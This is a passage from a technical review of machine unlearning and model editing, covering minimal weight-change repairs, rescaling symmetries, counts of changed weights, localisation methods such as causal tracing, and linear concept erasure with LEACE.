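A short calculation helps explain these results. Suppose the watermark's label leads another label by a gap g, and the hidden units have values hᵢ. The smallest output-layer change that closes the gap is g/(2Σhᵢ) measured by L∞ and g/max(hᵢ) measured by L1. In the eight-weight network, g is 4 and the hidden values are (0, 2), which gives 1 and 2, as before. Switching to the runner-up label always takes the smallest change, because it has the smallest gap, and this was the case for all 100 watermarks.

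To minimise L1, the solver puts the whole change on one weight leaving the most active hidden unit. In the example that Goldberger and colleagues plot, the L1 solution changes one weight by about 35, while the L∞ solution changes almost all of the 1,500 weights by up to about 0.32. A single large change doesn't affect the scores of images that leave its hidden unit inactive, but it can overwhelm the scores of images that activate it. This is probably why accuracy under L1 was usually excellent but once fell to 0.56.

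The L∞ changes disturbed nearly every image a little, so the loss of accuracy was larger on average but very consistent. Much of this disturbance was unnecessary, because only the 300 weights that feed the two competing labels can help to switch a watermark's label. Moving the other 1,200 as well doesn't increase the L∞ distance, as long as none of them moves further than the largest change among the 300.

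Removing more watermarks widened the difference in average accuracy between L∞ and L1. After five were removed, average accuracy was 0.59 under L∞ and 0.86 under L1. Removing all 100 under L∞ left an accuracy of about 0.05, which is worse than guessing. Goldberger and colleagues stopped at five watermarks under L1 because the solver became too slow. They say the absolute values in L1 rule out a linear program, although a standard rewriting with one extra variable per weight would make the distance linear.

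In one run using L1 distance, an edit meant to remove five of the 100 watermarks removed 80, without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary digits. The constraint covered only the five, and neither the distance nor the accuracy showed that the other 75 were gone. Someone unlearning a few facts from a larger model could lose related ones in the same way, and would find out only by testing for them.

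### An aircraft-avoidance network that resisted repair

The same paper describes an attempt to repair part of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. One proposed implementation consists of 45 networks. Earlier verification work had found an input on which one of them violated a rule about when to advise a weak turn or no turn.

Goldberger and colleagues wanted the rule to hold for every input. They made the smallest change that fixed the known faulty input, ran a verifier to look for another violation, added any it found to the list of inputs to fix, and repeated. The first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by a few thousandths at most. They stopped the verifier after several days, while it was still checking the third repair.

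The faulty inputs found along the way were fairly far apart, so the fault was probably too large for a few examples to represent. Unlearning a subject with a list of questions carries the same risk, because a model can appear to have unlearned the answer to every question on the list while still knowing the subject.

### Changing several layers

Refaeli and Katz built 3M-DNN to allow changes in more than one layer. The tool splits the network in two at a hidden layer and picks new activations there for the misclassified input. The first part must produce these activations, and the second must turn them into the right label. Fixing each part is then a one-layer problem that the earlier method can solve. 3M-DNN adds the sizes of the two changes under L1, or takes the larger under L∞, and then tries other activations until it reaches its time limit.

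Changing two layers instead of one brought very small gains. In 2,000 single-input repairs of a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units, the average L∞ size of the repair was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. Average accuracy was 0.9397 with two layers and 0.9394 with one. The one-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

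A single run that could change three layers found a repair of size 0.251 after an hour, which was larger than any of the 2,000 one-layer repairs. Allowing changes to more layers can't make the true minimum larger, so the search most likely failed to find it.

### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem with weight distance is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the eight-weight network, multiplying the second hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 changes them from (2, −1) to (20, −10), and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes them from (−1, 1) to (−0.1, 0.1). The unit's value is now ten times as large but counts for a tenth as much, so no output changes on any input. Yet the L2 distance between the old and new weights is about 20.2, compared with 1.41 for the repair that removed a whole label.

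This rescaling leaves the network's outputs unchanged because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) for any positive α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all weights that such rescalings can reach the "scale orbit". Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* that this orbit is unbounded, so the L1, L2 or L∞ distance between two networks can be made arbitrarily large without changing either network's outputs.

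*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that exchanging two hidden units, along with all their weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged. In the eight-weight network, this exchange moves the weights by an L2 distance of 4.5. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have similar symmetries. For example, multiplying an attention head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves every attention score the same.

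This objection predates its use against unlearning. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that Dinh and colleagues used it in 2017 against measures of flatness, which describe how quickly a network's loss rises as its weights change.

Rescaling can change which repair is the smallest, which matters more than the contrived examples of large, harmless moves it also produces. The table gives the smallest L1 change that fixes (3, 4) before and after rescaling the second hidden unit by 10.

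| Layer changed | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Output layer | 2 | 0.2 |

The original and rescaled networks behave identically before repair, but their smallest one-layer repairs are in different layers. With the original weights, the smallest repair is in the first layer and does not change the label of (3, 1). With the rescaled weights, it is in the output layer and changes that label, so the two networks no longer behave identically after repair.

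The toy network of Refaeli and Katz has the same weakness. Their two-layer repair has a distance of 2.11, smaller than the one-layer repair's 2.21, partly because it removes a weight of only 0.01 going into one unit. Multiplying that unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 turns the 0.01 into 1. The two-layer repair's distance then rises to 3.1, making the one-layer repair the smaller change.

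Rescaling also affects gradient-based methods. According to *Path-conditioned training* (2026), equivalent starting weights generally follow different paths under gradient-based training. Two equivalent copies of a model can therefore end up at different distances from their starting weights, and behave differently, after the same unlearning procedure.

### When weight distance is still informative

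Most unlearning methods do not deliberately rescale units, and they start from one fixed set of weights. A small enough move from there does guarantee a small change in the outputs. Gonon and colleagues quote an earlier bound for a network with L layers, at most W units per layer, and weight matrices whose norm is at most R. The change in its outputs on an input x is at most

(W‖x‖∞ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1)

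times the L∞ distance between the weights. With R = 2 and 30 layers, the last factor alone is more than 500 million. For a large network, the guarantee is too loose to be of practical use.

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ask why some training examples are harder to unlearn than others. One measure of difficulty they consider is the smallest L1 weight change that flips the model's prediction on the example, which is the minimal modification problem again. In their experiments, they recorded how far four unlearning methods moved the weights when removing single images from classifiers trained on three datasets, rather than solving for the minimum. They compared this distance with a score that combines how well the method forgot the image and how well it preserved test performance.

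The rank correlation between distance and score depended on the method. It ranged from −0.43 to −0.81 for gradient ascent and for NegGrad and SCRUB, two methods that also protect retained behaviour, so smaller weight changes went with better scores. For SalUn, which updates only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the forget set, the correlation was 0.36 and 0.26 on two datasets and −0.18 on the third.

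Rizwan and colleagues suggest that SalUn breaks the pattern because a hard example may depend on a few identifiable neurons, which SalUn can alter without much harm to the rest. Alternatively, the score may reflect different things for different methods. For the other three, its correlation with test accuracy is at least 0.91, so the negative correlations mostly mean that smaller weight changes did less damage. For SalUn, the score follows the drop in confidence on the forgotten image more closely, so a positive correlation could just mean that moving the weights further produced more forgetting.

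On either explanation, weight distance is more useful for comparing runs of one method on one model than for comparing different methods. Researchers also use L2 distance to predict relearning, where a larger distance is better.

### Moving the weights on purpose

Staying close to the original model can also harm privacy. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning. Many unlearning methods take only a few small steps, so the difference between the two sets of weights is roughly the gradient of the forgotten example mixed with gradients from retained data. The attacker can filter out much of the retained-data gradients and search for an image whose gradient matches what is left.

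WARP is an add-on for existing unlearning methods. At intervals during unlearning, it looks for a transformation g of the weights θ that minimises

Σ ‖∇ℓ(x; g·θ)‖² − β‖g·θ − θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the forget set, ℓ is the loss, and the loss on retained data may rise only by a small tolerance. The first term makes the gradients of the forgotten examples smaller. The minus sign before the second term rewards moving the weights further, the opposite of what the minimal modification problem asks for.

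Maheri and colleagues use rescaling in some experiments, including one on reconstructing 100 forgotten images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Rescaling reduced the reconstructions' similarity to the original images from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels on a standard measure. Most of their other results use updates at right angles to the layer inputs that retained data produces. These updates roughly preserve the outputs on retained data but may change outputs on other data, so they are not exact symmetries of the network.

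With these projected updates, the attacker became worse at telling forgotten images from ones the model had never seen. The attack's score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.659 to 0.533 for one unlearning method but only from 0.938 to 0.907 for another. The paper reports a reduction of up to 92% in the attacker's advantage, but the scores for the most improved method imply about 79%. Test accuracy barely changed for most methods, and the largest drop was about one percentage point.

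Distance alone does not provide this protection. If a plain rescaling were the last step, an attacker could bring both models to a common scale and recover the original difference, however far the weights had moved. Rescaling partway through is harder to reverse because the later unlearning steps start from different weights. In both cases, privacy depends on whether the attacker can separate the effect of forgetting from the other changes to the weights.

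### Corrected distances

The simplest correction is to divide the change in each layer by the size of that layer's weights. This handles a rescaling of the starting model that multiplies one whole layer by 10 and divides another by 10, because each layer's change scales with its weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) distinguishes this layer-wise rescaling from neuron-wise rescaling, where each hidden unit can have its own factor. A relative distance per layer does not correct for neuron-wise rescaling, and it still counts a pure rescaling as a change.

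A stronger correction is to put both models into a standard form before comparing them, for example by rescaling each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) includes a normalisation of this kind. Normalising completely removes the effect of rescaling, but the choice of standard form is arbitrary. Setting the outgoing weights to length 1 instead would give different distances and possibly a different ranking of repairs.

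One could avoid choosing a form by taking the smallest distance over all rescalings of both models, but Gonon and colleagues note that this minimum may be difficult to compute. They instead propose a distance based on paths through the network. Each path from an input to an output has a product, which is the result of multiplying the weights along it. The path distance is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute differences between the two models' products. In the rescaled network, the path from the first input through the second hidden unit to the first output has the product 20 × (−0.1) = −2, the same as 2 × (−1) in the original.

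The table shows each distance for the eight-weight network. The repair is the change of (1, −1) to the output layer, and the last column gives the size of the equivalent repair on the rescaled network. An ideal distance would be zero in the first two columns and have the same value in the last two.

| Distance | Rescaling one unit | Exchanging the units | Repair | Repair after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
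| L2 | 20.2 | 4.5 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Relative L2, larger of the two layers | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| L2 in standard form | 0 | 9.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Path distance | 0 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

None of the four distances is zero when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. This matters little for a model unlearned in small steps, because its units generally stay in place, but it matters a lot for comparisons with a retrained model, whose units may be in any order. Those comparisons require matching the units first, and the best match is not always clear.

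Path distance gives a much tighter guarantee. Gonon and colleagues prove that the outputs on x change, in L1, by at most the path distance times the larger of 1 and the largest absolute entry of x. The first-layer repair, from −1 to −1.5, has a path distance of 1. At (3, 4), the bound is therefore 4, which equals the actual change in the outputs, from (−2, 2) to (0, 0).

The guarantee holds only if no weight changes sign. The one-weight repair (2, 0) turns a weight of −1 into 1, so the bound does not cover it. The theory also excludes attention, so it does not apply to transformers. The distance is also hard to compute, because a deep network has far too many paths to list. Two passes through the network are enough if no path product has grown, as when pruning sets weights to zero. Most unlearning methods increase some weights and reduce others, so the same calculation gives only a lower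 bound for them.

Even a distance that accounted for every symmetry would treat all inputs alike unless it was also weighted by the data the model is likely to receive. In the watermark experiment, a large change to one weight barely reduced accuracy in some cases and reduced it by more than 40 percentage points in others, depending on how the network used the hidden unit behind that weight for ordinary digits.

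## Number of changed weights, neurons and layers

Counting changed weights instead of measuring how far they moved avoids the rescaling problem, because the equivalent edit to a rescaled network changes the same weights. However, the result depends heavily on what one counts.

Each of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, has a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, in which each column holds the outgoing weights of one neuron. A rank-one edit to this matrix, the kind that ROME makes, adds uᵢvⱼ to the entry in row i and column j, where u is a list of 4,096 numbers and v is a list of 14,336. If none of these numbers is zero, the edit changes all 58,720,256 entries, but the 18,432 numbers in u and v describe it completely.

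The rank of a change to a weight matrix is the smallest number of products of a column vector and a row vector that add up to it. The table compares the rank-one edit with deleting a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, and with changing one outgoing weight in every layer.

| Unit | Rank-one edit | Deleting one neuron | One weight per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 58,720,256 | 4,096 | 32 |
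| Neurons whose outgoing weights change | 14,336 | 1 | 32 |
| Layers | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Rank, summed over matrices | 1 | 1 | 32 |

Changing one weight in each layer is the smallest edit when measured by the number of weights changed, but the largest when measured by the number of layers changed or by rank. The rank-one edit changes 0.7% of the model's weights, 3% of its layers and none of its attention heads, which carry information between words.

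Even the term "changed neuron" is ambiguous. The rank-one edit changes the outgoing weights of all 14,336 neurons in the layer but doesn't change their activations on any given text.

### Changes of basis

The number of changed weights also depends on the coordinates used to write the matrix. Suppose an edit adds 1 to all four entries of a two-by-two matrix. Rotating the output coordinates by 45 degrees turns this into a change of √2 in each of two entries. Rotating the input coordinates as well turns it into a change of 2 in one entry. The L2 size stays 2 and the rank stays 1, but the number of changed entries falls from four to two to one.

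Some of these rotations leave a real model's outputs unchanged. In a Llama-type model, an engineer can merge the scale factors of the normalisation steps into the neighbouring weights, then rotate the activations that pass between layers and adjust those weights to compensate. With the right rotation, u has only one nonzero entry, and the rank-one edit changes 14,336 weights instead of 58.7 million. No rotation of this kind can simplify v, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

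Researchers who want units with a clearer meaning than weights or neurons often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable idea. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for a layer of Gemma 2 2B whose activations have only 2,304 numbers. An autoencoder with more features divides the same activations more finely, so an edit to one feature in a small autoencoder may count as an edit to several in a larger one.

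### Rounding and thresholds

A weight has changed if its new value differs from its old one, so the number of changed weights depends on the precision at which they are stored. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose an unlearning method adds 0.00005 to every weight of about that size in a model originally stored in bfloat16. All of these weights have changed in a 32-bit copy, but none have changed once the result is saved in bfloat16, because each is rounded back to its old value.

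A count of changed weights can also make a change look larger than it is. Comparing a 32-bit original with a 16-bit copy makes nearly every weight look changed, even if nobody has edited the model. Some training procedures also shrink all the trainable weights slightly at each step, including those unrelated to the forget set.

The usual remedy is to ignore changes below some threshold. For changes of (0.3, 0.001, −0.4, 0.002), the count is 4 with no threshold, 2 with a threshold of 0.01 and 1 with a threshold of 0.35. A threshold also brings back the rescaling problem, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 can raise a small change above the threshold.

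In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a threshold by comparing weights that should have changed with weights that should not. Their basic score, the AUC, is the probability that a random weight from the first group changed more than a random weight from the second. It is 1 for perfect targeting and 0.5 for changes that favour neither group. They also try versions that adjust for the typical change within each matrix, or that check whether unlearning reversed the change that stored the fact. For each method, they report the version with the highest AUC.

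### How methods choose what to change

*SIMU* (2025) notes that some methods restrict their updates to selected layers, and others to selected neurons or single weights. SalUn (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) selects single weights. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to every weight in the original model, and selects the weights whose gradients are largest in absolute value. For four weights with gradients of size 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.8, a threshold at the median of 0.3 would select the first and last. SalUn then freezes the other weights and trains the selected ones so that the model gives random wrong labels to the forget set, while a retain loss helps preserve its performance on the remaining data.

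By default, the mask covers 50% of the weights, which is too large a share to count as minimal. This is an upper limit on how many weights change, since some weights in the mask may stay the same. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would affect the forget loss, but it doesn't show whether the change would also affect the loss on retained data.

*WAGLE* (2024) selects weights by estimating how removing each one would affect the forget loss, then adjusting for the weight's effect on the retain loss. The user chooses how many weights to select. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared WAGLE with other methods on Llama 3 8B, with each method limited to changing about six million weights, or less than 0.1% of the model.

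Selective pruning, by Pochinkov and Schoots, removes whole neurons without retraining the rest. It ranks neurons by the ratio of their activity on forget data to their activity on retained data. A neuron with an average absolute activation of 2 on forget data and 0.5 on retained data has a ratio of 4, so it would be removed before a neuron that averages 3 on both, which has a ratio of 1. The method removes a small percentage of the neurons, measures the activity of those that remain and repeats, so the share of the model it changes depends on how much forgetting the user wants.

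PISCES, a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to edit weights. It finds the features that represent an unwanted concept, then looks for neurons whose outgoing weights strongly express those features. It suppresses the features in those weights and leaves the rest of each neuron's output roughly as it was. The share of the model it changes varies with the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature is usually spread over all 2,304 of a neuron's outgoing weights, so editing a feature in 100 neurons would change about 230,000 weights, or 0.01% of the model.

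Muhamed and colleagues change no weights. Their method monitors selected features while the model processes a prompt. If enough of the prompt's words activate them, it sets those features to a large negative value, which blocks the hazardous knowledge. They tested it on 522 biology questions from WMDP that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50% for RMU, and stayed above 99% on similarly selected MMLU questions. However, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

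### Editing knowledge where the model stores it

Many of these methods assume that the best weights to edit are the ones that store the unwanted knowledge. The ROME paper looked for these weights with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the model's representation of the subject in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" until the model stops answering "Seattle". It then restores the original activation at one layer and word position at a time. If this brought "Seattle" back, the paper treated it as evidence that the layer helps to retrieve the fact.

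In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, an older open model, and found that the success of each edit was almost unrelated to the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The edited layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

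Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is tracing methods, not localisation in general. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it tends to find the parts of the model that turn a known fact into the next word. Guo and colleagues looked instead for the earlier layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a simple classifier, given only the model's activations, became much better at predicting the sport.

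They then trained only the selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, giving the main localisation methods the same number of trainable weights. The table shows the results of making the models unlearn that certain athletes play basketball. A layer's feed-forward block is the part that contains its neurons.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
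|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

Training the parts chosen by causal tracing mostly stopped the model from giving the answer to the original prompt, but it still got 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. Training the fact-lookup layers worked in both formats. Its advantage over training the whole model was much smaller, at 8.6 points on multiple choice and 1.8 points on MMLU. In a separate task that replaced each athlete's sport with another, the fact-lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions more often than the other edits did, by over 40 points.

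A likely explanation is that edits based on tracing changed how the model outputs the fact without removing the fact itself. After these edits, the classifiers could still recover the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also counted the weights that a pruning mask of about six million weights removed from each part of the model. They say that tracing methods remove a higher proportion of the parts that report facts than of the parts that look them up. For causal tracing, the figures barely support this. The mask removed 0.11% of the reporting attention heads, 0.15% of the reporting feed-forward weights and 0.13% of the lookup weights. For CounterFact edits, the fact-lookup layers contain 1.13 billion weights, about 12% of Gemma-2-9B, the model that the counts appear to describe.

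### Tests with a known storage location

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights store a fact. Boglioni and colleagues therefore built models in which they chose which weights would store particular facts. They took 1,200 fictitious people, with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, from the PANORAMA dataset and divided them into six groups. During further training of two OLMo models, text about each group could update only its own random 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. When each group's share was only 1% or 2%, the models failed to memorise the details reliably.

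They then tried to unlearn three of the groups and keep the other three. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits one matrix in each of five layers. MemFlex updates the parts of the model where the gradients for the forget data and the retained data differ. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can update every weight. The "oracle" can update only the weights that store the forget set. These are the results for email addresses on the 7-billion-weight model.

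| Method | AUC | Forget text predicted | Retained text predicted | Probability of retained answers | MMLU change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

Only the oracle forgot the addresses without serious damage elsewhere, and its edits were generally among the hardest to reverse by further training. MemFlex reduced the probability of the retained answers to almost zero, though it looks as good as the oracle if one only checks whether the model's top choice for each piece of text is right.

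The AUC of 0.5 is weaker evidence against AlphaEdit and MemFlex than it may seem, because the storage weights are scattered at random. Every large matrix contains about the same proportion of them, so a method can't raise its score by choosing which matrices to change. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that real models may store facts in a less scattered way, or not in any well-defined place. They don't compare the oracle with the same training method restricted to an equally large random set of weights, so it's unclear how much of the oracle's success came from changing the right weights and how much from changing fewer.

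Qian and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. They inserted invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, through one of two sets of weights. These were apparently the model's own weights and a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that makes low-rank changes to the model's matrices. Their locator identified which set held a fact with an AUC of 0.981. They then unlearned each of 36 facts through each set, with about six million trainable weights either way. Editing through the adapter worked better for 35 of the facts, and only 17 were stored in the set that was better to edit.

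This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. If each set stored half the facts, as the paper's 18 matched pairs imply, any set that nearly always wins will match the storage location about half the time. The experiment shows that one kind of edit can be so much more effective that where a fact is stored hardly matters, but not that storage is irrelevant when choosing between similar weights.

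They propose ranking possible edits by their predicted effect. For each neuron's outgoing weights, they estimate how one step of the actual unlearning method would change the loss on several kinds of data:

score = (forgetting − larger of the two kinds of damage) / (effect on neutral text + a small constant).

The two kinds of damage are to the retain set and to other behaviour that the user wants to protect, and the score ignores damage below zero. If a step on one neuron's weights would give 0.8 of forgetting, 0.3 of damage and an effect of 0.2 on neutral text, the neuron scores about 2.5. Another neuron with 1.0 of forgetting, 0.9 of damage and the same effect on neutral text scores only 0.5, although it has more influence on the forget set.

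Qian and colleagues also compared ten existing or simple ways of choosing neurons on the 7-billion-weight LACUNA model, with equal budgets, and scored each by forgetting minus damage. The best choice depended on the unlearning method. Projected Causal ranked first with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, while FILA ranked eighth with NPO and second with SimNPO. Storage location can't explain much of this variation, because each neuron's outgoing weights again contain about the same share of the scattered storage weights.

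Choosing neurons at random came ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO, but on a version of TOFU it came third of ten with both methods, well ahead of WAGLE and MemFlex. Qian and colleagues' scoring method, followed by a check that can swap some of the selected neurons, led in 19 of 20 comparisons on TOFU, though often by very little. With a third unlearning method on LACUNA, it trailed five of eight alternatives on average.

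These experiments give little support for editing whichever weights a localisation method identifies. The oracle's results suggest that knowing exactly which weights store something can be very useful, but current methods rarely find those weights. Even when they do, other weights may be easier to edit.

### Small counts and side effects

A small count guarantees that some inputs are unaffected. Deleting a neuron has no effect on inputs that leave it at zero, and a rank-one edit has no effect when the activations entering the matrix are at right angles to v. In the Llama matrix, such an edit leaves 14,335 of 14,336 dimensions untouched. But if v points along the average activation, the edit still affects almost every real input.

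The count also doesn't limit how far each weight moves, which is why changing a single weight to remove a watermark sometimes did so much damage.

Freezing half the weights also doesn't reliably protect performance on the retained data. Fan and colleagues compared SalUn with random labelling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When they removed half the training images, accuracy on the remaining ones was 94.3% with SalUn and 99.6% with random labelling. SalUn was closer to the retrained model overall, mainly because it matched that model much better on a membership inference test. In a separate test on an image generator, the result depended on which weights were changed rather than how many. A random mask produced noisy images and damaged classes that should have stayed the same, while SalUn's mask worked well.

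Measured side effects also depend on the test. AlphaEdit, which edited five matrices, preserved the model's MMLU score in the table above but damaged its knowledge of the people it was supposed to remember. SimNPO preserved that knowledge but lowered the MMLU score. Even the method that changes no weights has side effects, because Muhamed and colleagues set its threshold so that about 5% of retained text also triggers the filter.

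The same kind of edit can do more damage in one model than in another. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. For the same amount of forgetting, all three algorithms did less damage in models whose representations of the forgotten and retained knowledge overlapped less.

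## Erasing a concept from internal representations

If side effects depend on how much a model's representations of different things overlap, one can also measure how much the representations themselves change. A representation is the list of activations that a model produces for one input at one layer. Concept erasure edits these lists, usually without changing the weights, so that they no longer reveal a chosen attribute, such as whether a biography describes a woman or whether a word is a noun.

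*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change in the linear version of this problem. The distance it minimises is the average squared change from the original representation. The removal constraint is that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited representation better than a constant guess.

### What linear erasure requires

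A linear classifier adds up the activations, each multiplied by a weight, and adds a constant. "Better" refers to its expected loss under any convex loss function, which includes the cross-entropy loss used in most training. Belrose and colleagues prove that the constraint is equivalent to two simpler conditions:

- every group, such as men and women, has the same average representation;
- every activation has zero covariance with the concept, meaning that neither tends to rise in a straight line with the other.

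The proof relies on convexity. Replacing each representation with its group's average can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages are all equal, this replacement makes every representation identical, so a constant prediction does just as well. If the averages differ, a classifier that puts a small weight on the difference has a lower cross-entropy than any constant prediction.

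This guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose an activation is 0 for everyone in group A. In group B, it is −1 for two-thirds of people and 2 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so the constraint already holds. But if the groups are equal in size, assigning everyone below −0.5 to group B and everyone else to group A is right 83% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't force the AUC to 0.5 either. In this example, it is 0.67.

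### Deriving the smallest edit

LEACE considers edits of the form Px + b, where x is the representation, P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations and σ for the list of their covariances with the concept. The edit turns σ into Pσ, so the problem is to

minimise E‖Px + b − x‖² subject to Pσ = 0.

For a concept with two values, and a Σ that has an inverse, the solution simplifies to

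r(x) = x − σ · (σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ),

where μ is the average representation. The expression σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the least-squares prediction of how far the concept is from its average. LEACE therefore moves each representation along σ, in proportion to how strongly the representation predicts the concept.

In one example, two activations, x₁ and x₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The concept z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its covariances with the activations are σ = (0.5, 0). The average representation is therefore (0.5, 0) when z = +1 and (−0.5, 0) when z = −1. The constraint Pσ = 0 makes the first column of P zero, so the edited representation can depend only on x₂. The best edit leaves x₂ unchanged and replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, which is 0.8x₂ and has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

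| Edit | New representation | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Erase everything | (0, 0) | 2.00 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 1.00 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.36 |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − 0.5z, x₂) | 0.25 |

All four edits erase the concept linearly. Oracle LEACE, from the same paper, makes the smallest change that can achieve this, but it requires the concept label of every input it edits.

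The constraint fixes the direction in which the projection moves the points, but not the line they land on. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on the line x₁ = 0, which would be the smallest change if the points had to end up on that line. LEACE instead moves them to the line x₁ = 0.8x₂, which is closer to where most of them already are. This projection is oblique because the direction of movement is not perpendicular to the line.

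The solution also doesn't depend on how much weight each activation gets. If errors in x₁ count a hundred times as much, LEACE's error rises to 36 and the orthogonal projection's to 100, but 0.8x₂ is still the best guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that the solution is the same for every norm that comes from an inner product, including all weighted versions of L2. They add that such norms approximate other measures of divergence, including KL, when the change is small. The result doesn't extend to L1 or L∞, so the choice of norm can still matter, as it did for weight changes.

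LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but not for every input. It moves the unusual point (−1, 1) by 1.8, while the orthogonal projection moves it by 1.

LEACE and the orthogonal projection both keep only x₂, so LEACE's smaller average change doesn't preserve more information. More generally, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted after either one makes the same predictions, as long as its training includes no penalty on large weights. The smaller change instead helps components already trained on the original representation, such as the later layers of the same network. For example, a unit in the next layer that computes x₁ + x₂ has an expected squared error of 0.36 after LEACE and 1.00 after the orthogonal projection.

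### Comparison with earlier projection methods

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. In the example, a least-squares classifier uses the direction (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of x₂ cancels some of the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to the concept. Removing that direction leaves only the line through (0, 0) and (0.8, 1), and position along that line still has a covariance of about 0.31 with the concept. INLP therefore needs a second round, which erases the rest of the representation.

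RLACE, the method of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), alternates between training a classifier to predict the concept and adjusting a projection to raise that classifier's loss. It ends with an orthogonal projection, so erasing the concept in the example would take a change of at least 1.00. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) calculates an orthogonal projection directly from the covariances, and also erases the concept linearly if it removes enough directions.

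Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. Only LEACE brought a linear gender classifier down to chance with a small edit, which removed one dimension. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster. The table shows how the edits affected a linear classifier that predicts professions from the same representations. The gender gap is a kind of average, over all professions, of the difference in how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of men and of women.

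| Condition | Accuracy on professions | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the profession classifier undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only covers averages over all the biographies. Suppose some activation is higher for female nurses than for male nurses, and lower by the same amount for female surgeons than for male surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, the overall averages for men and women match, but a classifier can still treat men and women in the same profession differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes LEACE's global constraint from one that applies within each group of the task, here each profession.

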